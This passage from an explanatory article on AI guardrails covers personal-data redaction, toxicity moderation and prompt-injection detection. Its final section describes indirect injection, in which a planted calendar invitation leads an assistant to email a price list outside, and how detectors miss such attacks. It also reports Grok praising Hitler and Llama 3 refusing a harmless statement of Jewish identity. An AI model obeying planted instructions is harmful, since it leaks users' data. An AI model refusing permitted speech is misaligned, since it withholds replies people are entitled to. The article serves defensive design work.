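| Chen | 0% | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Choosing the most likely label for each token separately gives "begins a name" for Maya and "background" for Chen, which is not a valid sequence. The filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score without listing every possible sequence. "Begins, ends" scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, while "whole name, background" scores 0.35 × 0.45, or about 0.16, so the filter masks both words.

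The actual decoder also scores each step from one label to the next, and developers can adjust six settings that affect these scores. Suppose Chen had a 30% probability of ending a name and a 55% probability of being background. "Begins, ends" would then score 0.15, below about 0.19 for "whole name, background", and the surname would stay visible. A setting that multiplied the score for completing a longer name by 1.5 would raise 0.15 to about 0.23, so the filter would mask the surname. Settings like this increase recall but reduce precision, and developers can also adjust them the other way. Adding a new category, however, requires further training.

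### What the tests found

OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.960 for the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented texts in several languages, or 0.974 after correcting the dataset's labels. To make the corrections, OpenAI had a second model examine items that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. The model judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data, and human reviewers who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried the same approach on items the filter had missed, but the second model agreed with the reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The corrections therefore mainly raised precision, from 0.940 to 0.968. Recall, which matters more for preventing leaks, was 0.980 before and 0.981 after.

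The filter did much worse on SPY, a set of invented legal questions and medical consultations. Its F1 was 0.545, with a precision of 0.414 and a recall of 0.795. Precision was low because SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so masking a doctor's name counts as an error. The filter also missed about a fifth of the labeled personal data, which OpenAI attributes to SPY's unusual account numbers.

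Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, closed most of the gap. F1 rose to 0.879 with 1% of SPY's training examples and to 0.962 with 10%, so the filter can evidently learn a new labelling policy from little data. But the training and test examples came from the same artificial collection, and a clinic's real letters will vary more. A clinic would need its own labelled letters to train the filter and test it.

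Results from outside OpenAI are also lower. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, tested the model without fine-tuning. The model scored 0.855 on AI4Privacy, a general collection of personal data, but 0.596 on customer-support text and 0.559 on the Nemotron dataset. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o did better on medical, legal and financial text, but still scored only between 0.576 and 0.702. The customer-support result is a better guide for the shop than 0.974.

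OpenAI also measured how much the filter depends on clues such as "this is my home landline number". The table gives the recall for three arrangements, each tested on about 1,200 short English examples.

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person's name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
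| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Overall | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The filter can recognise an email address from its form, but a bare phone number could be almost anything. It did badly on postal addresses even with a clue in front. A longer letter would usually provide more context than these short examples, but a database record might not. If the shop's order system returns "442 222 47571" without the column name, the filter will often miss it. Because the phone numbers are in a known column, the shop's software can mask that column directly and use the filter for the free-text delivery note.

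The filter can also miss personal information when the clue that identifies it is too far away. In another test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later in the conversation. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such cases, but the filter's design may also limit recall. Each of its eight layers connects a token only to the 128 tokens on either side, so a definition more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens back can't affect the label.

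Unusual formatting causes other misses. Recall was 0.674 when the digits were written out as words and 0.631 with odd spacing, but 0.976 for addresses written like "emily[dot]com". When people spelled things out in the phonetic alphabet, only 27% of what the filter flagged was personal data, presumably because Charlie and Oscar are also names. These cases matter for an output guardrail because a user can ask the model to write a number in words, which a pattern that matches only digits would miss.

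The filter is weaker in some languages. In the six European languages of PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French. On texts OpenAI invented in thirteen other languages, F1 ranged from 0.933 for Portuguese to 0.758 for Hausa, where the filter missed about a fifth of the personal data. In a separate test with the clue placed first, recall was 0.956 for English but only about 0.72 for Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. The English figure is higher than the 0.863 in the table, apparently for the same 1,181 examples, so OpenAI may have counted correct answers differently in the two tests, but the gap between languages is large with either figure.

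OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". It recommends that each organisation test the filter on its own text, use it alongside other protections, and keep human review for sensitive work such as medicine and law. According to the model card, the filter may miss names more often when they are uncommon or follow regional conventions, so it may protect some customers less than others.

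### From one identifier to a whole document

A recall of 98% sounds close to complete, but a letter often contains several identifiers, and redaction fails if the filter misses any of them. Suppose each letter contains five, and the filter's errors are independent. The probability that it finds all five is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

so about 9.6% of the letters, or one in ten, still leak something. With a recall of 79.5%, as on SPY before fine-tuning, 68% would. To bring the share down to one letter in 1,000, the filter would have to find 99.98% of all identifiers.

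The errors are probably not independent, because a filter that misses an unusual surname in the first line is likely to miss it again in the signature. With an average recall of 98%, the share of letters that leak must lie between 2% and 10%. It is 2% if the filter misses either all five identifiers in a letter or none, in which case each leaking letter exposes all five. It is 10% if the filter never misses more than one identifier per letter.

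The published recall also counts tokens, not complete identifiers. If the filter masks "Maya" but leaves "Chen", half the name counts as caught, although the surname may be enough to find her. The filter may therefore hide fewer than 98% of complete identifiers.

### Masking, placeholders and blocking

OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an example email from Maya Chen to Jordan about a project. The filter replaces both names with [PRIVATE_PERSON], so a reader can't tell who wrote to whom. It also masks a product launch date and a project file number. The launch date doesn't identify a private person, and it was the main point of the email.

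*ASIRF* (2026) proposes a system for context-dependent redaction, and treats a missed piece of personal information as a severe failure and a false alarm as mild over-redaction. This is reasonable for a file that a company is about to publish. But over-redaction can also do harm in an assistant used at work, and OpenAI cautions that it can remove details someone needs for a review or a decision.

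Consistent placeholders preserve more of the meaning. The application replaces Maya Chen with PERSON_1 and Jordan with PERSON_2 throughout, and keeps a table matching each placeholder to its name. The model can then write "PERSON_1 has asked PERSON_2 to confirm the date", and the application can put the real names back before the user sees the reply. This works particularly well for data the user pastes in, because the provider never receives the names and the user still gets a useful answer.

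The table is itself sensitive, so the shop has to protect it. Using the same placeholder throughout also makes PERSON_1 easier to identify, because it connects everything the text says about her. The application has to recognise that "Maya", "Ms Chen" and "M. Chen" are the same person, or the model may treat them as three people.

Some systems instead replace personal information with realistic substitutes, such as made-up names. If the filter misses a real name, a reader may then be unable to tell it from the made-up ones. But a made-up phone number may belong to someone, and an agent with permission to make calls might dial it.

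Blocking loses the most information, but when a text contains several identifiers, it can work with a much less accurate detector, because it needs to find only one identifier while redaction has to find them all. For a text with five identifiers, a detector with 79.5% recall and independent errors has a 0.205⁵ probability of missing all five, or about one in 2,800. If the same detector were used for redaction, it would leave at least one identifier exposed in 68% of such texts. Blocking is less reliable than this when errors occur together, and it has no such advantage when the text contains only one identifier.

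Blocking suits texts that should contain no personal data, such as a file of product descriptions on its way to an outside supplier. If the filter finds a home address in it, something has probably gone wrong, and a person should look at the file. Blocking works poorly for customer support, where ordinary replies routinely contain names and addresses.

### When the right answer depends on the reader

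The sentence "your parcel went to 14 Mill Lane" is a correct answer for the customer who lives there and a leak for almost anyone else. A detector that receives only the sentence will label the address the same way in both cases. Better recall doesn't help, because the text doesn't identify who will receive it.

Fine-tuning can teach a filter some distinctions like this. On SPY, it learned to mask details about the person asking and leave other people's details unmasked, and OpenAI has trained an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. These distinctions depend on clues in the text or on general knowledge, but whether the customer in this chat may see order 4471 depends on who has logged in and what the shop's database contains.

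The application can supply some of that information by comparing the address with the logged-in customer's record, as it would an account number. This works for many questions about orders, but a customer who sent a gift to a friend may reasonably ask where it went. The friend's address isn't on the customer's record, so the check would also have to look at the order. The database may have no rule for a neighbour's name in a delivery note. A firmer limit is to give the assistant access only to records that this customer may see.

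### Identifying someone without a name

Even perfect detection of all eight categories would not make a text anonymous. Suppose a redacted complaint reads: "[PERSON] is a vet in Ashford and says the kettle leaked at her twins' birthday party." If the town has 20,000 adults, one in 1,000 is a vet, half of the vets are women and one woman in 50 has twins, the expected number of matching people is 20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 = 0.2. The description therefore very probably fits only the customer who wrote the complaint, and a neighbour might recognise her.

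None of the remaining details is an identifier by itself. Privacy Filter often keeps such details because it was trained to prioritise personal identifiers over context only loosely tied to a person. Removing every detail that might help identify the person would leave little of the complaint, and the shop needs to know that the kettle leaked.

The risk also depends on what other information the reader has. A stranger cannot identify the customer from "Order 4417", but any employee with access to the order system can. Under the GDPR, information without a name can still be personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. A shop that stores redacted conversations should therefore still restrict access to them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

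## How is toxic output recognised and stopped?

People agree much less about what is toxic than about what a home address is. If a chatbot tells a user "People like you don't belong in this country," it is abuse. In the summary of a court case, the same sentence may be evidence that a man harassed his neighbour, and a lawyer would want it word for word. A history teacher may quote it from an old leaflet for a class to discuss. A detector that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish these uses.

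What counts as harmful also depends on the audience. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out that talk about dating may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for under-18s. They describe the policy of the gaming platform Roblox, where they work. Some of its 25 categories, such as political figures and invitations to leave the platform, would not count as harmful in most other places.

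Whether a text counts as toxic depends on a company's content policy, so the company has to write down what it forbids, for which readers and with what exceptions. Under many policies, hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, counts as more serious than ordinary rudeness.

### One reply, four kinds of detector

The customer in the earlier example, who reports that a courier abused her, might ask the shop's assistant to confirm her complaint. The assistant writes: "You told us that the courier called you a stupid cow and said people like you don't belong in this country. We have sent your complaint to the delivery company." The shop wants this reply to go out, although it would never want the assistant to address a customer in the courier's words.

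The oldest method is a word list. A program compares each word of the reply with a list of banned words. If "stupid" is on the list, the program blocks insults that use the word, but also harmless replies such as "that's not a stupid question". Removing the word lets both through. Either way, the program would let the assistant tell a customer "people like you don't belong in this country", because none of those words is offensive by itself. A word list still makes sense for a few slurs that the assistant never needs to write.

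An attribute classifier scores a text for a fixed set of qualities, such as insult, threat and attack on someone's identity. A company builds one by paying people to label many thousands of comments, then training a model until its scores match their labels. For the courier reply, the classifier might return 0.82 for toxicity, 0.76 for insult and 0.04 for threat (invented figures). A guardrail with a toxicity threshold of 0.7 would block the reply. The classifier usually gets a short text without the conversation around it. Although the words "you told us" show that the assistant is quoting, the classifier may give them little weight if its training comments rarely contained quoted insults.

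Llama Guard, from Meta, is the best-known example of a moderation model, a language model trained to classify conversations. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories with their definitions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. Software can turn this verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

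score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of moderation models, calculates a score by dividing the probability a model gives "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities it gives "unsafe" and "safe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.24 and "safe" 0.56, the score is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. Because the prompt includes the customer's complaint, the model has the information it needs to recognise that the assistant is only repeating it.

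A moderation model learns a particular policy in training, but a developer can put other categories into the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this, replacing one model's built-in policy with the rules of the social network Bluesky. However, a model trained on one policy may not follow another. On a test based on Roblox's policy, Nandwana and colleagues measured an F1 of 3.5% for Llama Guard 3, compared with 51% to 97% on twelve public tests. Roblox's own model reached 79.6%, but only 20.3% when trained without the examples the team had generated, mostly from Roblox's rules.

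The newest kind of model is trained to apply whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral as models of this kind, but lists Qwen3Guard as having a built-in policy. Models that accept a developer's policy were rare until recently. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces another, found only three among the major systems it surveyed.

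The shop could write this policy: "Block insults aimed at the customer. Allow quoted insults when the assistant confirms a complaint." Given this policy and the conversation, gpt-oss-safeguard can reason about the exception before it gives a verdict, and the courier reply should pass. Shieldstral works by answering questions. In the Bluesky test, the researchers gave it the full policy and asked ten questions about each post, one for each forbidden category. A post was classed as safe if every score was below 0.5. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score. A children's learning app could use the same model without retraining, but with a policy that bans even quoted insults, and the courier reply should then fail.

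The wording of the policy is therefore part of the detector. If the shop had written "block insulting language", it would have banned the reply it wants to send. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that written rules alone do not steer a general-purpose model reliably, and recommends testing how changes to the prompt affect its decisions. Details unrelated to the policy can also matter. Hu tested four models on three datasets each. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed whether a model leaned towards false alarms or misses in four of the twelve cases, while rewording the instruction changed it in only one.

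When a detector flags the courier reply, the shop can tell the model to rewrite it, describing the abuse instead of quoting it: "You told us that the courier insulted you and made a remark about where you come from." The customer still gets her confirmation, and the shop can keep the exact words in the complaint file in case the delivery company needs them as evidence.

### The rise and end of Perspective API

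For most of the past decade, the standard attribute classifier was Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Programs sent it short texts, and it returned scores for toxicity and related attributes. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

Researchers also adopted it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers tested Perspective as a detector in 83 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training text in 29. The remaining 18 were critiques.

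Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the people who labelled the training comments could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these two conditions. The scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a comment in that collection was toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one in 100 texts in the shop's traffic is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for the same text are then 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A shop that used 0.8 as p in the expected-cost rule would therefore block far too much.

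Hartmann and colleagues found three main problems in how researchers had relied on the service. One was that many papers claimed more than the scores could support, by treating toxicity as a measure of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

Results also shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 unchanged language models in a well-known benchmark. In a guardrail, an update like this would change which replies customers receive even if the shop kept the same threshold.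 A shop can catch the change by running the same few hundred labelled examples through the detector every week.

The third problem was unequal treatment. Perspective flagged African American English and posts by or about LGBTQ people too often. Researchers outside Jigsaw could measure the difference but not trace its cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the comments or how.

These errors also spread, because some developers filtered their training text with Perspective and then used it to grade the resulting models. A model that had picked up Perspective's mistakes could still get a good grade. Competitors that publish nothing about their tools may be no better. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published an unusual amount about Perspective, including evidence of its biases.

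Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. From January, a guardrail that still calls Perspective will get no score, and if it fails open, it will let every reply through unchecked. Developers can't simply reuse the old threshold with a new detector, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different there. They should run both detectors on the same labelled messages before Perspective closes.

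Hartmann and colleagues recommend replacing Perspective with models whose weights anyone can download, because users can then keep using the same version. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness to Perspective, since the model can change while its name stays the same. They have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare old results with new ones.

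### Clear cases and hard ones

Current moderation models are good at recognising openly harmful text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, though it did not run every system on every test. The prompt test used 100 harmful prompts in each of eleven categories and 300 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts and 95.8% of the harmful responses, with no false alarms on either.

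The researchers left out borderline prompts, so these figures describe easy cases. They are also a weak measure of toxicity detection, because hate speech made up only 100 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. A detector that missed half of the hate speech could still catch 1,050 of the 1,100, or 95%. Waibl and colleagues left the hate speech category out of the set of responses because models tended to agree with hateful statements without adding anything harmful, but a shop would still want to block such replies.

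Easy cases matter because some of the worst public failures are obvious. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posts replies on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, in effect adding an output guardrail after the damage was done. It later apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. Reuters reported on 9 July that a Turkish court had blocked access to some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. A current moderation model would probably have caught the praise of Hitler. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey but not in many other countries, so the model might well have allowed those insults unless xAI had written a rule against them into its policy.

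Performance drops when the harm is less obvious or the policy is unfamiliar. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings and wrote requests and responses that broke or obeyed them. Some requests were plain, and others hid the same intention in professional or bureaucratic language. The first three columns of the table give recall on this test, and the last gives the same models' F1 on RTP-LX, an existing collection of toxic prompts in many languages.

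| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Responses | Toxic prompts (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

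OpenAI's moderation service found almost nothing on the first test but did reasonably well on toxic prompts. It checks for categories such as hate and violence, and many of the regulations' rules fall outside those categories. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues trained on similar requests, received the rule along with the text. The other models' low scores therefore show mainly that they were enforcing a different policy.

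The two models that had the rule still missed more than half of the harmful responses, which Zhao and colleagues had deliberately made borderline, with no openly malicious wording. Across the whole dataset, human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average, so some of the misses are debatable. The high recall on requests also came with false alarms. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of the harmless plain requests.

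Moderation models differ in whether they judge prompts or responses more accurately. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 71% on prompts and 84% on responses, while WildGuard reached 84% on prompts and 77% on responses. Prompts can be harder to judge when the harm depends on a specialist term. One harmful prompt asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations, which would mislead investors because a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk. A model that can't interpret the term may miss the harm in the prompt, but a response may spell out the deception in ordinary words. The shop should therefore test an output guardrail on responses, because a good score on prompts may not carry over.

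Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service scored below 1% on both parts of this test, which shows that a bank can't rely on a toxicity filter to stop bad financial advice. The scores are a poor reason to reject either service as a toxicity detector, because a polite question about haircuts contains no abuse. The specialised model that Choi and colleagues built scored about 93% on both parts, but its training data was made in much the same way as the test. Several members of the team with banking experience checked the finance labels, while the medical and legal labels rest on agreement between language models. Some labels are open to dispute. For example, one financial prompt labelled harmful asks how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which is not always illegal.

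### Languages other than English

Perspective supported 18 languages, but its scores were not comparable between them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that it scored German text as more toxic than it should. A guardrail that used one threshold for all languages would let through abuse in Hindi and block harmless messages in German.

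Newer models still have this problem. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97%. A company that tests only in English will therefore overestimate how well it protects people who use other languages. According to *SingGuard* (2026), models often fail on prompts in other languages because they flag too few of the harmful ones. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of misinformation prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% in other languages.

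Training a guardrail in the languages it has to check helps a great deal. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers English and ten Indian languages, and its F1 on prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the others. PolyGuard, built for 17 languages, scored 0.96 on the toxic prompts of RTP-LX, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57. However, a small gap between languages on a test doesn't guarantee a small gap in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that many tests are machine-translated from English and often lose local expressions, so an insult that exists only in Igbo would not appear in them.

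### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

Classifiers treat some groups' harmless language as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, traces the evidence back to a 2018 study that showed how words for identities become false signals. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, a classifier learns to give comments containing the word a higher toxicity score. In Jigsaw's own early tests, a classifier rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

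A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues found the same for dialect. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the data. Annotators labelled significantly fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. A later study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

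The pattern persists in recent tests. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxicity scores from toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, were 1.8 times higher on average for African American English than for standard American English. In an example from Hu, two of the older open models in the comparison flagged someone's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Another model, which rarely raised false alarms, let through "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no offensive words.

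Current general-purpose models make similar mistakes when a developer gives them only a policy. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave three models the official definitions of hate speech, offensive language and normal speech, then had them sort 500 social media posts. Of these, 137 mentioned a protected group but were not hate speech according to the dataset's labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified 41% of the 137 as hate speech, compared with 49% for Gemma 4 and 55% for GLM-5.2. Some of the 137 posts were offensive in other ways, so a strict guardrail might have blocked them anyway.

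The rates varied widely between groups. Gemini wrongly flagged nine of the 11 posts about Jewish people and four of the 29 about women. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test grouped posts by the people they mention, not by who wrote them, and Hu did not break the results down by dialect, so neither test shows whether today's models still penalise African American English as toxic-bert does.

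A language model can make the same mistake without a separate classifier. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", apparently because it treated the sentence as discriminatory. Replacing the guardrail would not fix this, since the refusal comes from the model's training.

### What reduces the errors

Badhe and Tiwari tried to correct the models without retraining them. A second, stronger model studied the mistakes on 480 labelled posts and wrote about ten extra rules. The classifying model must check the exceptions before the rules that define a violation, and each rule includes a note on when it doesn't apply. For the courier reply, an exception might cover a writer who reports abuse, with a note that it doesn't apply if they endorse what they quote.

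These rules cut the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the models labelled hate speech to between 17% and 34%. On Gemini, the rules corrected 79 of the 500 decisions but made 37 correct ones wrong. Posts about Jewish people improved least, with wrong flags falling from nine of 11 posts to seven. On a second dataset, where the main problem had been missed hate speech, the rules raised accuracy but increased wrong flags from two of 27 posts to five. The method therefore helps on average, but a developer has to test its effect on each group using far more than 27 posts.

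A dedicated moderation model is another option. In Hu's comparison, all four dedicated models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Those models are a few years old. One of the newer general-purpose models, gpt-5.4-mini, raised false alarms on 9.7% of harmless texts and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

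A developer could also raise the threshold for everyone, but that lets more real abuse through. Raising it only for texts in a particular dialect would require a second classifier to guess the dialect, and would leave people who write in that dialect less protected from abuse written in it. Better training labels avoid this trade-off because they improve the scores.

### When an unequal detector blocks

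A guardrail with these biases withholds replies from particular people. Ghimire argues that the threshold looks like a neutral rule but turns biased scores into discrimination. Suppose two customers make the same harmless joke, the first in standard English and the second in African American English. The classifier scores the first version 0.45 and the second 0.81, which is 1.8 times as high. With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail blocks only the second customer.

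An overall error rate can hide a detector's higher error rate on messages that mention a minority group. For example, a detector might check 10,000 harmless messages, of which 1,000 mention the group. If it wrongly flags 10% of those and 1% of the rest, it blocks 100 messages that mention the group and 90 others. The overall false-positive rate is 1.9%, which sounds acceptable, but more than half of the wrongly blocked messages mention the group, although only a tenth of all the messages do.

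A fairness measure can fail to show that a detector makes more mistakes on one group's messages than on another's. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), an audit of moderation classifiers, uses demographic parity, which compares the share of texts flagged in each group and counts equal shares as fair. Suppose two groups send 1,000 messages each, and the detector flags 100 from each. If the first group sent 100 abusive messages and the second only 20, at least 80 of the second group's flags are mistakes, but the measure shows no difference. The shop should compare false-positive rates between groups. It should also compare recall, because Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups, so the same people can have harmless messages blocked and still receive abuse.

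*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that people must be able to contest moderation decisions, and that language models should only assist the humans who make those decisions. A shop can't have a person approve every reply while a customer waits, but it can put a complaint button next to each blocked reply, have someone review the complaints the same day, and add the mistakes they find to the examples used to test the detector.

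## How is prompt injection detected, and what do detectors miss?

A prompt injection can be a polite request to send a file, with no insults or personal data in it. The only thing wrong with it may be who wrote it, so a detector has less evidence to use than when it looks for a card number or a slur.

### Why models follow planted instructions

When software looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the command and the name separately, so the database won't run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any tool outputs into one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to produce the next token.

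Developers mark where each part of the prompt begins, and they train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat tool outputs as information rather than instructions. Models usually behave this way after training, but nothing in the software forces them to. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as the equivalent attack on databases.

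A model can't ignore every instruction in the text it processes, because the right response to an instruction depends on what the user asked for. If an email contains the sentence "Please return the signed form by Friday", a user who asks for a summary wants the assistant to report the request, while a user who writes "deal with this email for me" wants it to return the form.

Suppose a sales manager has an assistant that can read her calendar and files and send email. In a direct injection, the user types the attack. The manager might try to persuade the assistant to ignore a limit its developer set, for example. In an indirect injection, someone else attacks her through content the assistant reads. An outsider might send her a meeting invitation with instructions in the description to email her price list to an outside address. When she asks what she has on Thursday, the assistant calls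 the calendar program and the description becomes part of the model's input. The model may then make a call that sends the price list, even if she never opened the invitation.

The outsider has no access to her files, but the assistant does, so a successful injection lets the outsider use her permissions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed a company's data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 and knew of no customers harmed by it.

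### The planted text or its effect

An account number in a reply is a leak in itself, but planted text does harm only if it changes what the model does. A guardrail can therefore look for either the text or its effect. In the manager's case, it could check the invitation before the model receives it, or the outgoing email before the mail program sends it. The earlier check will sometimes block text that the model would have ignored. The later check avoids that, but if it misses the attack, the price list is sent.

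A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested fifteen models both as detectors and while they carried out a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that case in the detection test. Asking the model separately whether the page contained an attack could therefore have caught those cases, though with some false alarms.

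### What each kind of detector needs

A pattern rule checks each tool output against a list of phrases that attackers have used before. It can also look for text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white page. The rule needs only the text, but its list covers only known phrases, and an attacker can make the same request in countless ways and in any language. It also flags harmless text about attacks, such as a security bulletin that quotes one.

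A small classifier can recognise prompt injections whose wording nobody has listed. If it flags a tool output, the application drops the output or stops the task. Developers can add a classifier without changing the agent or its model. Many of these classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, so the software has to split a long document and check every piece. They also usually don't receive the user's request. In the manager's case, a classifier could recognise that the description asks an assistant to send a file, but it couldn't determine whether she wanted the file sent.

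A judge model can receive both the user's request and the tool output. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked two general-purpose models whether a tool output was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as in a moderation model. An instruction to email a price list stands out when the request was only about Thursday's appointments. However, the application has to run a model with seven or eight billion parameters on every tool output. The judge is also a language model, so an attacker can try to influence it through the same tool output.

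Much larger judges still make mistakes. Among the leading models that *BrowseSafe++* tested as detectors, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate, 3.8% to 4.8%, with an F1 of 84% to 87%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also raised few false alarms, but only because it flagged so little, and its F1 was 20% to 26%. A model could miss an attack in one representation of a page and catch it in another, so an application that checks only one will miss some attacks the model could have found.

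### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes to represent the text it has read so far. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little work. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe can be the fast first stage of a cascade, in which case it blocks nothing itself and each false alarm only triggers one more check. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't build a probe because it can't access the model's internal numbers.

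It is hard to know what a probe has learned. Probes are usually trained on recorded attacks on an agent. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read an injected tool output, and the negative examples are other moments in the same recordings. But these moments also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. If the injection were always in the third tool output and made it unusually long, a probe could get a perfect score on this data just by recognising long third outputs. In use, it would raise false alarms on harmless long outputs, such as the calendar entries for a busy week.

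This can be ruled out by comparing outputs that differ only in the injection. For the manager's assistant, that means recording the same calendar call twice at the same point in the conversation, once with the planted description and once with a harmless description of the same length.

### Comparing the action with the task

A guardrail can also compare each action the agent proposes with what the user asked for, without examining the planted text. This check needs the user's request, the proposed tool call and its arguments, and often a record of earlier steps. A question about Thursday's appointments gives no reason to send an email, so the guardrail can block the call however the attacker worded the invitation.

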